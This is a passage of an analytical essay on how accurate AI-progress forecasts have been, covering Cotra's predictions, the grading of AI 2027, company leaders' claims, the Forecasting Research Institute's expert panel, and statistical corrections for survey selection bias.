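AI Digest and the AI Futures Project ran a second survey, which closed on 25 January 2026. Its questions resolve at the end of December, so it has no scores yet. The best early evidence comes from Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who finished third in the 2025 survey. She wrote on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that her 2025 forecasts were somewhat too high on benchmarks and much too low on revenue. She forecast revenue of $110bn for the end of 2026. Todd reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had already reached a combined annual rate of $100bn by July.

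Cotra also made ten less formal predictions for 2026, five that she thought about 80% likely and five about 20% likely. She checked them in mid-August, with help from two AI models, in *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026). AI had beaten a Pokémon game and solved the hardest problem at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and could probably make a simple visual novel. It had arguably also produced mathematics good enough for a top journal, which she had thought unlikely. It was still far from able to organise a wedding for 100 guests.

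Cotra concluded that AI was reaching milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. But by her own count, AI had passed about three of the five likely milestones and one of the five unlikely ones. Her probabilities implied that it would pass four likely milestones and one unlikely one by the end of the year, so her forecasts will look too slow only if AI passes several more by then. She also notes that she chose tasks partly because they were easy to specify, and that such tasks are easier for AI.

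### AI 2027

The best-known forecast from this community is *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. It follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, which focuses on AI that speeds up AI research. Its systems fully automate coding by early 2027 and lead to superintelligence by the end of that year.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* presents the *AI 2027* authors' forecasting records as a reason to take them seriously. Lifland ranked first in a forecasting programme at RAND. In 2021, Kokotajlo wrote an essay predicting the years to 2026 that turned out to be broadly right. Scott Alexander, who owns the blog, helped write *AI 2027*, so this endorsement isn't independent.

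Choosing forecasters because of one striking success is also a form of selection. Suppose 100 people each write an essay forecasting AI progress. Ten are skilled and each have a 50% chance of being broadly right, while the other 90 each have a 5% chance. On average, 5 skilled writers and 4.5 unskilled ones will succeed. Success is good evidence of skill in this example, since it raises the probability that a writer is skilled from 10% to 53%, but nearly half of the successful writers were just lucky.

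The scenario described the single course of events its authors considered most likely. Todd points out that this came earlier than their median forecast. In February 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for full coding automation was 2029, and Lifland's was in the early 2030s.

That month, the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compared the scenario's predictions for 2025 with what had happened. It put progress on the measurable predictions at about 65% of the scenario's pace. The table also includes Todd's revenue comparison for September 2026.

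| Measure | *AI 2027* | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, from 72% | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company worth $500bn | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, end of 2025 | $18bn | About $20bn |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, September 2026 | $38bn | About $65bn |

The 65% figure depends heavily on the averaging method. The authors averaged within categories first, which gave between 58% and 66%. They did this because seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, where progress was mostly on schedule, and they didn't want that subject to dominate. A simple average of the 15 predictions was 75%, and the median was 84%. The authors were grading their own work, but they chose a figure lower than either of these.

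By mid-2026 the authors estimated that the world was moving at 70–90% of the scenario's pace. They had also removed some old predictions from the calculation, including one for SWE-bench in mid-2025, where AI had made only about a fifth of the predicted gain. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the change in method.

The scenario's final year, 2027, ran from 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, those waits become 32 and 51 months, so the events of 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. This calculation assumes that the delay stays proportional. In the scenario, AI does more and more of the research, so an early shortfall could lead to a larger one later. The authors also expected growth in computing power to slow, which moved their estimate to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

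The revenue forecast for September 2026 was about 40% too low, even though the scenario's critics generally considered it extreme. The AI Digest respondents had also underestimated revenue. The two forecasts aren't independent, because Lifland and his colleague Romeo Dean worked on both, but neither fits the idea that people with short timelines overestimate everything about AI. Epoch AI quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's view that models become impressive as fast as people with short timelines predict, but useful only as fast as people with long timelines predict. Revenue is the main evidence against his claim about usefulness.

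### Objections to the scenario

The timing in *AI 2027* depended mainly on "time horizons", a measure from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The original forecasting model extended the trend in time horizons until AI could replace human programmers, and assumed that the trend would speed up.

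The forecast depends heavily on whether the doubling time is assumed to stay constant or shrink. Suppose AI can do one-hour tasks today and that length doubles every four months. Tasks that take a working year, about 2,000 hours, are then 44 months away. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, they are only 27 months away, and the curve reaches tasks of infinite length after 40 months. The two curves are hard to tell apart at the start from a few data points.

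The graph that accompanied the scenario also contained an error. The AI Futures Project found that time horizons had grown at 66% of the pace in that graph, but at 104% of the pace in a typical run of the model behind it. Critics can fairly hold the authors to the curve they published, but the 104% figure is better evidence of how good the model was.

The authors now accept that nobody knows what time horizon an AI would need to replace programmers, or how fast the trend will accelerate. In 2026 they added two other methods, based on AI companies' revenue and on how much AI speeds up their programmers. All three methods gave Kokotajlo nearly the same date, which he found reassuring. But he had chosen the inputs to all three, and the authors acknowledged that they might have been subconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views.

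Self-selection is one reason it is hard to measure how much AI speeds up programmers. In a randomised trial by METR, experienced open-source developers took longer when they could use the AI tools of early 2025. The trial came out after *AI 2027* and led the scenario's authors to lower their estimate of how useful AI had been at its start. In a reply to readers, the AI Futures Project argued that the scenario's grade is therefore arguably too harsh, since AI improved a lot during 2025 but from a lower base. A later METR study found a speed-up of between 4% and 20%. METR thought this was too low, because developers who expected AI to help them a lot were less willing to join a study that would sometimes make them work without it. Anthropic's technical staff, asked for their own estimates, gave a median of twice as fast.

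Naam (2026) raises a broader objection in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He compared the scenario's time horizons with internal OpenAI and Google data on how AI performs in real work. At an 80% success rate, the scenario's time horizons were 111 times as long as those in OpenAI's data and 114 times as long as those in Google's.

However, most of that gap isn't specific to *AI 2027*. Naam also estimated time horizons for current models from their benchmark scores, and these were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The scenario's time horizons were therefore only about three times as long as the benchmark estimates, a delay of about six months if horizons double every four months. The rest of the gap exists because benchmark tasks are cleaner than real ones. This is a serious problem for any forecast that uses benchmarks to predict when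 AI will automate research, including *AI 2027*.

FutureSearch, a forecasting company, notes that Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their AGI dates later during 2025 and earlier again in early 2026. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributes the second change to faster progress in coding than they had expected. People who hold a view only because of their temperament wouldn't have moved their dates later when progress was disappointing. But part of the 2026 change came from a judgement that is hard to check. Kokotajlo had thought AI would need to manage three-year tasks before it could replace programmers, and he lowered that requirement to one year after a new Anthropic model impressed him.

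### Company leaders

The heads of AI companies see unreleased models, but they also gain more than anyone if people believe AI will soon transform the economy. One reader objected that Todd's *The case for AGI by 2030* opened with these executives' opinions, and compared this to asking cryptocurrency executives about the future of cryptocurrency.

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks twelve prominent public predictions. By mid-August 2026, it had graded five of them, four as wrong and one as correct. The correct one predicted a gold-medal score at the 2025 mathematical Olympiad. Company leaders made three of the wrong predictions, and the fourth was Geoffrey Hinton's claim that AI would soon make radiologists obsolete. The Ledger picks the "loudest" predictions, which probably makes leaders look less accurate than a complete record would.

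Todd, by contrast, thinks company leaders were too optimistic in the previous 18 months, but "only a little". He suggests that if a leader said something would happen in six months, one should have expected it to take six to 18 months, or one to three times as long.

| Prediction | Original deadline | Three times the wait | Position in late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dario Amodei of Anthropic, March 2025: AI will write 90% of code | September 2025 | September 2026 | Missed for code in general |
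| Sam Altman of OpenAI, January 2025: AI agents will join the workforce | End of 2025 | End of 2027 | Missed, but arguably true since |
| Elon Musk of xAI, 2024: AI will be smarter than any human | End of 2025 | 2029 | Not true |
| Anthropic, March 2025: "powerful AI" will exist | Early 2027 | End of 2030 | Open |

Amodei's prediction is the only one in the table whose extended deadline has passed. In autumn 2025, he said it had come true inside Anthropic. About a year after the prediction, GitHub reported that AI wrote around 46% of code where programmers had its assistant switched on. Todd's rule therefore works for this prediction if Amodei meant code at leading AI companies, but probably not if he meant all code.

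Altman's prediction about agents fits the rule better. The Ledger counts it as a miss, and the AI Futures Project agrees that general-purpose agents struggled to attract users in 2025. But by early 2026, agents that write software had become far more useful and popular. Musk's prediction was much further off. AI has since proved theorems that generations of mathematicians had failed to prove, but as Cotra's list shows, it still can't do some things that ordinary people can do.

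Some predictions by leaders came true on time. In 2023 Amodei said that a model that seemed like a well-educated person over an hour's conversation could be two or three years away, and current models can do this. Altman expected AI to handle tasks lasting days during 2026, according to a comment on *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*. In January Cotra forecast a 24-hour time horizon on software tasks, at a 50% success rate, by the end of the year, but by early March she thought this was clearly too low. Altman's prediction therefore looks right for software at that success rate, but not for the messier work Naam describes. Todd adds that Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, was one of the few people to foresee AI's recent progress in mathematics. The AI critic Gary Marcus had called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

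Leaders may also be more careful when investors can check their numbers. In September 2024, OpenAI projected revenue of $11.6bn for 2025. Its annualised revenue grew from about $5.5bn at the start of 2025 to $20bn at the end. If it grew at a constant percentage rate, revenue for the year would be about $11.2bn, close to the projection. Outsiders who answered the AI Digest survey had seen OpenAI's projection and still underestimated how fast AI revenue would grow.

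The evidence supports part of Todd's judgement. Leaders' predictions about specific abilities, such as coding and mathematics, were often roughly right or came true months late. Predictions that AI would surpass people in general did worse, though we can't yet tell how much worse under a rule that allows predictions three times their stated wait. Todd also has a stake in the answer, because he co-founded 80,000 Hours, which encourages people to work on AI risk, and argued in 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. But he also reports his own errors, and in both of his clear misses on the expert panel he joined, he predicted too little progress.

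Anthropic's prediction will be a better test because the company defined what it meant. Its "powerful AI" would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, including biology, engineering and mathematics. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* says Anthropic appears to be the only AI company with an official timeline, and explains why its author doubts the date. Redwood Research works on AI safety, so even people who work on AI safety disagree about forecasts this early.

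## The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

AI company leaders and people who expect AGI very soon came to the subject through their jobs or their beliefs. The Forecasting Research Institute has tried to reduce this self-selection with the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which it started in June 2025. It invites experts based on their citations, papers or employers, regardless of their views on AI. Roughly every month, it asks the panel five or six questions about AI. Because the same people answer each time, the institute can also see when they change their minds, which Metaculus's published medians don't show.

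*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that 339 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public took part over the first three surveys.

### How the institute chose the experts

For computer science, the institute invited the most-cited AI authors, highly cited younger ones and the lead authors of the best-reviewed papers at two leading conferences. It found economists mainly through citations of their work on technology and growth. For industry, it looked for named contributors to leading models and technical staff at AI companies that had raised at least $500 million. For policy, it picked five researchers at random from each of about 62 think tanks or think-tank programmes. It widened these lists when they produced too few members.

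Invitees could also recommend other people, which added 172 names. The institute asked them for two people they expected to agree with and two they expected to disagree with, so that they wouldn't only suggest like-minded friends.

Most of the people on the lists didn't take part. The last column of the table sorts all 339 experts by their current job and includes people from outside the lists.

| Field | People on the lists | Took part | Share | Experts on the panel |
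| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Computer science | 719 | 61 | 8.5% | 76 |
| Economics | 773 | 66 | 8.5% | 68 |
| Industry | 1,640 | 57 | 3.5% | 76 |
| Policy | 881 | 96 | 10.9% | 119 |
| All | 4,013 | 280 | 7.0% | 339 |

The other 93% refused, never replied or never finished a survey. AI Impacts got a higher response rate of 15% in 2023, but LEAP asks much more of its members. The median expert spends 44 minutes on each survey. The institute pays about $167 per survey, plus prizes for accuracy and for good explanations. Superforecasters were far more willing to join. The institute invited 67 of them through the forecasting company Good Judgment, and 60 superforecasters have taken part.

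### The selection that remains

People with ties to effective altruism made up 14% of the experts invited and 28% of those who answered, so they were about 2.4 times as likely to take part as everyone else. Murphy and colleagues defined these ties broadly, including anyone who works on AI safety or whose employer has received money from the movement. Staff of the leading AI labs made up 18% of those invited but only 8% of those who answered, so they were about 40% as likely to take part as everyone else.

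If both groups expect AI sooner than most experts do, the errors from having too many of one and too few of the other would partly cancel out. Murphy and colleagues also weighted the answers so that each group's share was close to its share of the people invited, and their main results hardly changed. But weighting can't show whether the lab staff who joined think like those who didn't.

The panel may also miss some of the best-informed answers. Several members skip questions on which they have inside information, presumably because their employers require it. This is the reverse of selection on information, since knowing more about a question makes these members less likely to answer it.

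If optimism led people into AI companies, industry experts should expect faster progress than economists do. Murphy and colleagues found only small differences among the four fields, few of them statistically significant. But only 20 of the 76 industry experts worked at one of five leading AI companies, so an optimistic culture inside a few firms would barely change the industry group's median. The small differences may therefore be compatible with the large gap between Anthropic's staff and the public.

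The public sample is selected too, since it consists mostly of people who had put a lot of effort into the institute's earlier studies. The institute weighted their answers to match the US population on age, gender, ethnicity, income, education and political party, but that doesn't correct for an unusual willingness to fill in long surveys. Murphy and colleagues checked whether careless answers explained the public's lower forecasts. Members with good forecasting records in other studies didn't consistently expect more or less progress than those with poor ones.

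### Forecasts and outcomes

The table compares median forecasts with what has happened since. The METR row gives time horizons at an 80% success rate. LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) consists of very difficult programming problems.

| Measure | Experts | Superforecasters | Public | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FrontierMath, end of 2025 | 31% | Similar to experts | 27% | 41% |
| FrontierMath, end of 2030 | 75% | Similar to experts | 50% | 94% by September 2026 |
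| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), end of 2026 | 14% | – | – | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | – | $90bn | – | $100bn by July 2026 |

Experts only moderately underestimated AI scores on FrontierMath for 2025. The median expert gave a 25% chance of a score above 41.3%, so the result was just inside the range they considered likely. Their forecast for the end of 2030 was much less accurate. The median expert gave a 25% chance of a score above 93% by then, but Todd reports that AI had reached 94% more than four years before that date.

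The 2025 forecast also allows a rare comparison between a panel chosen by stated criteria and volunteers with short timelines. Respondents to AI Digest's survey gave a median forecast of 40% for the same test and date, which was nearly the exact result. The LEAP experts forecast nine points less, even though they answered at least five months later and had more recent evidence. But the two groups started from different numbers. Many of AI Digest's respondents had just seen OpenAI announce a score of about 25%, while LEAP told its members that the best independently measured score was 19%. The volunteers' accuracy was also partly luck, because errors in opposite directions cancelled out.

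The coding forecast proved wrong even sooner. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports median expert forecasts, made in late 2025, of 14% for 2026 and 33% for 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. The institute concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. A reader pointed out that the test had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five, and that earlier models had together solved three. A model that solves a fifth of such problems on average would solve at least five out of 15 about 16% of the time. Todd reports a higher score of 53%, which makes luck less likely to explain the whole forecasting error.

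When the institute began its survey on 20 April 2026, the best model had a time horizon of 1.5 hours on METR's measure. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That was already above the public's median forecast for the end of the year and close to the other two groups' medians.

The experts' forecasts also implied a sharp slowdown. To go from 1.5 hours in April to 3.4 by the end of 2026, the time horizon must double about every seven months. But the Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert did not expect eight-hour tasks until 2030, which implies a doubling time of more than three years after 2026. The superforecasters' median of 2028 implies about 20 months. A median date should allow for the chance that progress stalls, but only a large chance would justify the experts'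 date.

As with the AI Impacts task forecasts, a 2030 forecast can so far be shown to be too low but not too high, which makes the long-range misses look more one-sided than they are. This affects the other forecasts in the table less, because their deadlines have passed or are only weeks away. AI has already exceeded every median in all of these except METR's.

Forecasts about the use of AI were less clearly wrong. According to Todd, most members expected AI to assist with 4% of work by the end of 2025, and the true figure was 5.7%. But the survey had given them a starting point of 2%, which researchers later revised to between 1.6% and 6.6%, with a midpoint of 4.1%. Members therefore expected the share to double, but it rose by about 40% from the revised midpoint. They may have overestimated the growth in AI use even though their forecast was too low. Todd adds that most forecasters, himself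 included, correctly expected no large effects on employment or economic output by late 2026.

### The forecasts for a Millennium Prize problem

The clearest miss was in mathematics. In August and September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the probability that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, an unsolved Millennium Prize problem. The institute's *Wave 2* (2025) gives the experts' medians as 10% by the end of 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Superforecasters and the public gave similar answers. OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, and in November Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude.

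| Group | When asked | Forecast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Concerned group in the adversarial collaboration | 2023 | 10% by 2030 |
| Sceptics in the same project | 2023 | 20% by 2030 |
| Published AI researchers | December 2024 | Even odds by about 2054 |
| LEAP experts | August–September 2025 | 20% by 2030, 60% by 2040 |

The adversarial collaboration's question also counted other famous problems but required AI to be responsible for the solution, while LEAP's required only substantial help from AI. Despite these differences, every group thought such a result unlikely by 2030. Todd, who was more bullish on benchmarks than most members, gave LEAP's event a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

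The LEAP experts' answers imply a 50% chance by about 2037 or 2038, roughly 16 years before the published researchers' date. This doesn't show that LEAP chose better forecasters, because its members answered eight months later, after AI had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and they had an easier event to predict.

Events given a 20% chance should happen about one time in five, so one such event isn't much evidence against the panel. The speed of the success is stronger evidence against it. If the experts' 10% for the period to the end of 2027 was spread evenly over time, they gave only about a 5% chance of success by November 2026.

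Members who gave high probabilities often cited a January 2025 statement by the head of Google DeepMind. He had said that his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems, later identified as Navier–Stokes, and might do so within a year or a year and a half. Most members who gave low probabilities didn't mention this or dismissed such statements from companies. One expert cited the president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prizes, who had said in June 2025 that AI was very far from contributing anything serious.

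OpenAI's solution came about two months after the end of the period DeepMind's head had named. The people with the strongest incentive to exaggerate also had useful information, although it is usually sensible to distrust someone with a product to sell. Forecasters who gave low estimates had relied partly on the fact that mathematicians had solved only one of the seven problems in 25 years. That record came from people working without capable AI, so it was a poor guide to what would happen once they had it.

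For the question to resolve positively, the Clay Institute must credibly report that someone has found a solution. If people found it with AI's help, a majority of five specialists must also agree that AI's contribution was original and important, and that the solution probably required it. AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic* (2026) reports that the Clay Institute is withholding the $1 million until mathematicians understand the proof and broadly accept it. According to MoveTheNeedle.news, Alpöge had released the proof as computer code, without a paper explaining it.

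LEAP's question requires only a reported solution, so it could resolve as yes before Clay pays anyone. But many forecasters who gave low probabilities pointed out that the prize rules require at least two years between publication and an award. They thought this made the 2027 and 2030 dates almost impossible, however capable AI became. Some of the experts' doubt was therefore about the prize rules, and the 20% understates their confidence that AI would be able to do the mathematics.

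If the question resolves as yes by 2030, the median expert will get a Brier score of 0.64. The quarter of experts who gave the highest probabilities (at least 50%) will score 0.25 or better, and the quarter who gave the lowest (10% or less) will score 0.81 or worse. Scores will therefore differ widely between individuals, but they can't show whether experts or superforecasters were more accurate, because both groups gave similar answers. The institute plans to find out what its most accurate members believe about other topics, which is possible because it follows the same people over time.

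### How the groups changed

In mid-2025 and again in April and May 2026, the institute asked members how much AI would affect society by 2040, on a ten-level scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 7 means a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. The averages below cover only people who answered both times, including 264 experts and superforecasters.

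| Group | Mid-2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

Superforecasters moved about twice as far as experts, which halved the gap between the two groups. Their average in spring 2026 was almost the same as the experts' average nine months earlier. The level they most often chose as likeliest also rose, from a technology of the decade to one of the century. The same people answered both times, so newcomers can't explain the change, as they might on Metaculus. The shift was still modest. Three quarters of participants stayed within one level of their first answer, while 15% rose by more than one level and 11% fell by more than one.

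On some other questions, superforecasters now expect more from AI than experts do. In spring 2026, their median date for AGI was 2047, compared with 2050 for experts. Both dates are conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, which each group gave an 80% chance. Without that condition, the experts' figures imply a 50% chance of AGI by about 2057.

In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters expected an advanced AI system 14 years later than AI experts did. Superforecasters now give an earlier date than the experts, though the two studies defined the system differently and asked different people. The three-year gap is also small compared with the experts' uncertainty, since the median expert gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065, again assuming it comes this century.

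The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* found the same order on a question about harm. Superforecasters gave a 70% chance that AI would cause an event by 2050 that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. Experts gave 62% and the public 35%. As recently as December 2025, experts had usually expected more progress than superforecasters when the two disagreed.

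These changes fit the idea that superforecasters were catching up on evidence. In 2022 they had underestimated AI's benchmark results by more than the experts had, so they had more to learn. If the experts had expected more from AI only because of their temperament, new evidence would have given superforecasters no reason to move towards the experts' forecasts.

Copying the experts, whose medians the institute published in November 2025, could explain why superforecasters reached the experts' forecasts, but not why they went beyond them. It is more likely that taking part in the panel changed their views. The median superforecaster spends 90 minutes on each survey, twice as long as the median expert, and presumably uses much of that time to read about AI. After nine months they are hardly outsiders any more, and superforecasters who never joined may have moved much less. Members of the public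 spend only 29 minutes on each survey, and their views barely changed.

A group can catch up with the experts without getting closer to the truth, because both groups follow the same news and could overreact to it together. The institute will never score the question about AI's impact in 2040, because it considers the answer too subjective. Questions on which the groups still disagree will provide a better test, such as the share of American ride-hailing trips in driverless cars in 2030. In mid-2025 the median expert expected 20%, the median superforecaster 8% and the public 12%.

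### The error in the 2030 scenarios question

The institute misreported the question behind one of LEAP's most quotable results. LEAP's first survey described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI matches or surpasses the best people at nearly everything, from writing prize-winning novels to running companies. The institute reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the rapid scenario. But the survey had asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would choose each scenario in 2030 as the best match for what had happened.

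*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), a forum post by Yarrow Bouchard, compares this to an election. A forecast that a candidate will win 55% of the vote doesn't mean the candidate has a 55% chance of winning. In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, titotal shows how far apart the two numbers can be.

Suppose someone gives rapid progress a 23% chance. They expect 90% of panellists to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% to choose it if it doesn't. The share they should expect is

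0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% = 36%

With the same assumptions, a person who expects 23% of panellists to choose "rapid" gives rapid progress only about a 4% chance. If they instead expect 70% of panellists to choose "rapid" when progress is rapid and 5% to choose it when it isn't, the same 23% forecast implies a 28% chance. The published figure is therefore weak evidence of how likely experts think rapid progress is.

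The best answer depends on the scoring rule. The institute used a penalty that grows with the square of the error, which makes 36% the best answer. If the penalty grew in proportion to the error, the best answer would be 20%, the share expected in the more likely case.

Few people would do this arithmetic in the middle of a survey. At least one superforecaster on the panel admitted misreading the question, and titotal thinks many others probably did too. Misreading might also help explain why the public's average for rapid progress was 26%, higher than the experts' 23% and the superforecasters' 14%, although the public expected less progress on most other questions.

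The institute corrected its wording by early December 2025. The report now says that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will choose the rapid scenario. The institute also defended the question's design, arguing that people may disagree in 2030 about how fast progress has been, but the panel's votes can be counted and used to reward accurate forecasts. titotal accepted that some questions need answers that can be scored, but wanted the institute to ask for the plain probability as well. The dispute concerns one of 18 questions, and titotal agreed that it doesn't invalidate the others.

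Bouchard also objected that even the slow scenario assumes a lot of progress. It includes household robots that can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes, and members had no option for near-stagnation. One of the report's authors replied that members only had to pick the closest match, and that some thought the slow scenario had already happened. Events since then show that scenarios that combine several predictions are hard to judge. In the slow scenario, AI "rarely produce[s] novel and feasible solutions to difficult problems", which is no longer true of mathematics, regardless of whether the prediction about robots comes true.

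The vote in 2030 will also depend on who is still on the panel, and the question told members that the panel's composition might change. The outcome of LEAP's AGI question, which asks when more than half of panellists will agree that AGI exists, also depends on who remains. That question asks for a probability and a date, so it avoids the reporting error. But if members who doubt AGI get bored and leave, the remaining panellists could reach that majority years before the original panel would have.

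## Correcting a forecast for who made it

Murphy and colleagues reweighted LEAP's answers because people with ties to effective altruism had joined more readily than other experts. Weighting is the most familiar way to correct a forecast made by an unrepresentative group. More ambitious corrections need an experiment within the survey, a record of past forecasts or a second group for comparison. Nearly all of them depend on an assumption about the people who didn't answer.

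### Weighting by recorded traits

Organisers sort respondents by a trait they know for the whole population, such as employer or gender, and give each person a weight:

weight = group's share of the population ÷ group's share of the sample

People with ties to effective altruism made up 14% of the experts LEAP invited and 28% of those who answered. Correcting for this would give each of their forecasts a weight of 0.5 (0.14 ÷ 0.28) and every other forecast a weight of about 1.19 (0.86 ÷ 0.72). If people with these ties gave an event a 40% chance on average and the others gave it 20%, the weighting would lower the overall average from 25.6% to 22.8%.

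Weighting removes the bias only if the people who answered in each group think like those who didn't. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, researchers in industry replied at 61% of the overall rate, so weighting by employer would count their answers more heavily. This would hardly change the overall median estimate of extinction risk, because the median was 5% in both industry and academia. But within each group, people's opinions may still have affected whether they replied.

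Weighting also makes a result less precise. The loss is small in the LEAP example, where 100 weighted answers carry about as much information as 91 unweighted ones. But if a group makes up 20% of the population and only 2% of the sample, each member's answer counts ten times, and a few unusual answers can move the average.

### Worst-case bounds

One can avoid assumptions about non-respondents by calculating the most extreme results that their answers could have produced. If a share r of the population answers, and a share s of those people hold some view, then

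r × s ≤ true share ≤ r × s + (1 − r)

About 15% of the researchers AI Impacts invited in 2023 answered. In one version of the question, 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or a similarly bad outcome. The share among everyone invited could be anywhere from 5.7% (0.15 × 38%), if no non-respondent agreed with them, to 90.7%, if every non-respondent did.

The width of this range equals the share who didn't answer, so a survey ten times as large with the same response rate would have an equally wide range. The range would be 35 percentage points wide for Müller and Bostrom's AGI group, where 65% replied, and 93 points wide for the lists LEAP recruited from.

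These bounds are hard to dispute but usually too wide to be useful. A mild assumption narrows them a lot. If the view is between half and one and a half times as common among non-respondents as among respondents, the true share is between 22% and 54%. This narrower range is only as reliable as the assumption, but critics can see exactly which assumption they would have to reject.

### How strong would the selection have to be?

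A sensitivity test asks how much a view would have to affect people's willingness to answer before the result changed in an important way. If people who hold the view are k times as likely to answer as everyone else, then

true odds = observed odds ÷ k

where the odds are the share who hold the view divided by the share who don't. For the 38% in the AI Impacts survey, the observed odds are 0.38 ÷ 0.62, or about 0.61.

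| k | True share who see at least a 10% chance |
| --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 55% |
| 1 | 38% |
| 1.5 | 29% |
| 2 | 23% |
| 3 | 17% |
| 5.5 | 10% |

If only a tenth of AI researchers hold this view, those who do must have been 5.5 times as likely to answer as those who don't. The first row covers the opposite case, in which worried people are less willing to fill in surveys.

The survey can't measure k, but other evidence gives some idea of its size. In LEAP, people with ties to effective altruism were about 2.4 times as likely to take part as other experts. For opinions about AI risk, k could be much smaller. If 70% of people with such ties and 30% of everyone else hold some view, and only the ties affect who answers, k is about 1.3. It would reach 3 only if the opinion itself strongly affected who replied, which is less likely when the invitation doesn't mention risk.

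Averages need a different test. *Assessing Selection Bias in Regression Coefficients Estimated from Non-Probability Samples* (2020) develops measures of selection bias for volunteer samples, where people's decision to take part may depend on the answer they would give. It cites earlier research showing that existing measures detected this kind of bias poorly.

Suppose respondents average 0.2 standard deviations more citations than the whole population, and citations have a correlation of 0.3 with the date people forecast for AGI. If only citations affect who answers, the average date is off by 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 standard deviations. If only the forecast affects who answers, and respondents have more citations only because citations correlate with the forecast, the average date is off by 0.2 ÷ 0.3 = 0.67 standard deviations. If forecasts have a standard deviation of 20 years, these errors are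 about one year and 13 years. The citation data look the same in both cases, but weighting by citations corrects only the first error.

### Randomised payment

The economist James Heckman proposed a way to estimate selection on unrecorded traits. The method needs something that changes who answers a survey but not what they think, such as offering payment to randomly chosen people. If people who answer without payment expect AI sooner than people who answer only when paid, enthusiasm probably affects who replies.

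In the usual model, people differ in their willingness to answer and reply if it exceeds some threshold, which payment lowers. If willingness follows a normal distribution and has a straight-line relationship with the answers, then

respondents' average = population average + ρ × σ × λ

where ρ is the correlation between willingness and the answer, and σ is the standard deviation of the answers. The last term, λ, is called the inverse Mills ratio. It measures how far the average respondent's willingness is above the population's, in standard deviations. It is large when few people reply and zero when everyone does.

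*Money, Time, and Grant Design* (2023) used this method in a survey emailed to about 131,000 American professors, randomly varying the incentives and reminders. Some professors could win a gift card, some could choose a charity to receive a donation, some got both offers and some got neither. They received zero, one or two reminders. The response rate was 1.9% among those with no incentives or reminders and about 4.5% among those with the most of both.

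Those rates imply a λ of 2.44 for the first group and 2.11 for the second. Suppose the professors had been forecasting HLMI, with a standard deviation of 20 years and a correlation of −0.2 between willingness and the date. The average date would be 9.8 years too early in the first group and 8.4 in the second. An analyst would see only the 1.3-year difference between the groups, and would have to extend that trend more than six times as far to estimate the average date if everyone had answered. With 500 answers in each group, the difference would have a standard error of about 1.3 years, as large as the difference.

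The study, in which professors said how a hypothetical grant would change their research, found no significant selection effect for any of the five possible answers. But its estimates are similarly imprecise. Extrapolating them to a full response gives a standard error of roughly 17 percentage points in the share choosing a typical answer, so quite strong selection could have gone undetected. This matters less for the study, which was designed to measure how answers varied with the size of a randomly chosen grant, than it would for a survey of AI timelines. *Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science* (2025) also uses randomised incentives and reminders to correct for selection among professors.

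The method fails if payment changes people's answers. *Causal analysis of ordinal treatments and binary outcomes under truncation by death* (2015) notes that researchers disagree about how incentives affect the quality of answers, which might improve if people feel they owe something. The method also relies on the common assumption that anyone who would answer for a small payment would also answer for a larger one. This may not always hold. One of the organisers of the AI Impacts survey recalled that an offer of $100 in an earlier year had, if anything, lowered the response rate.

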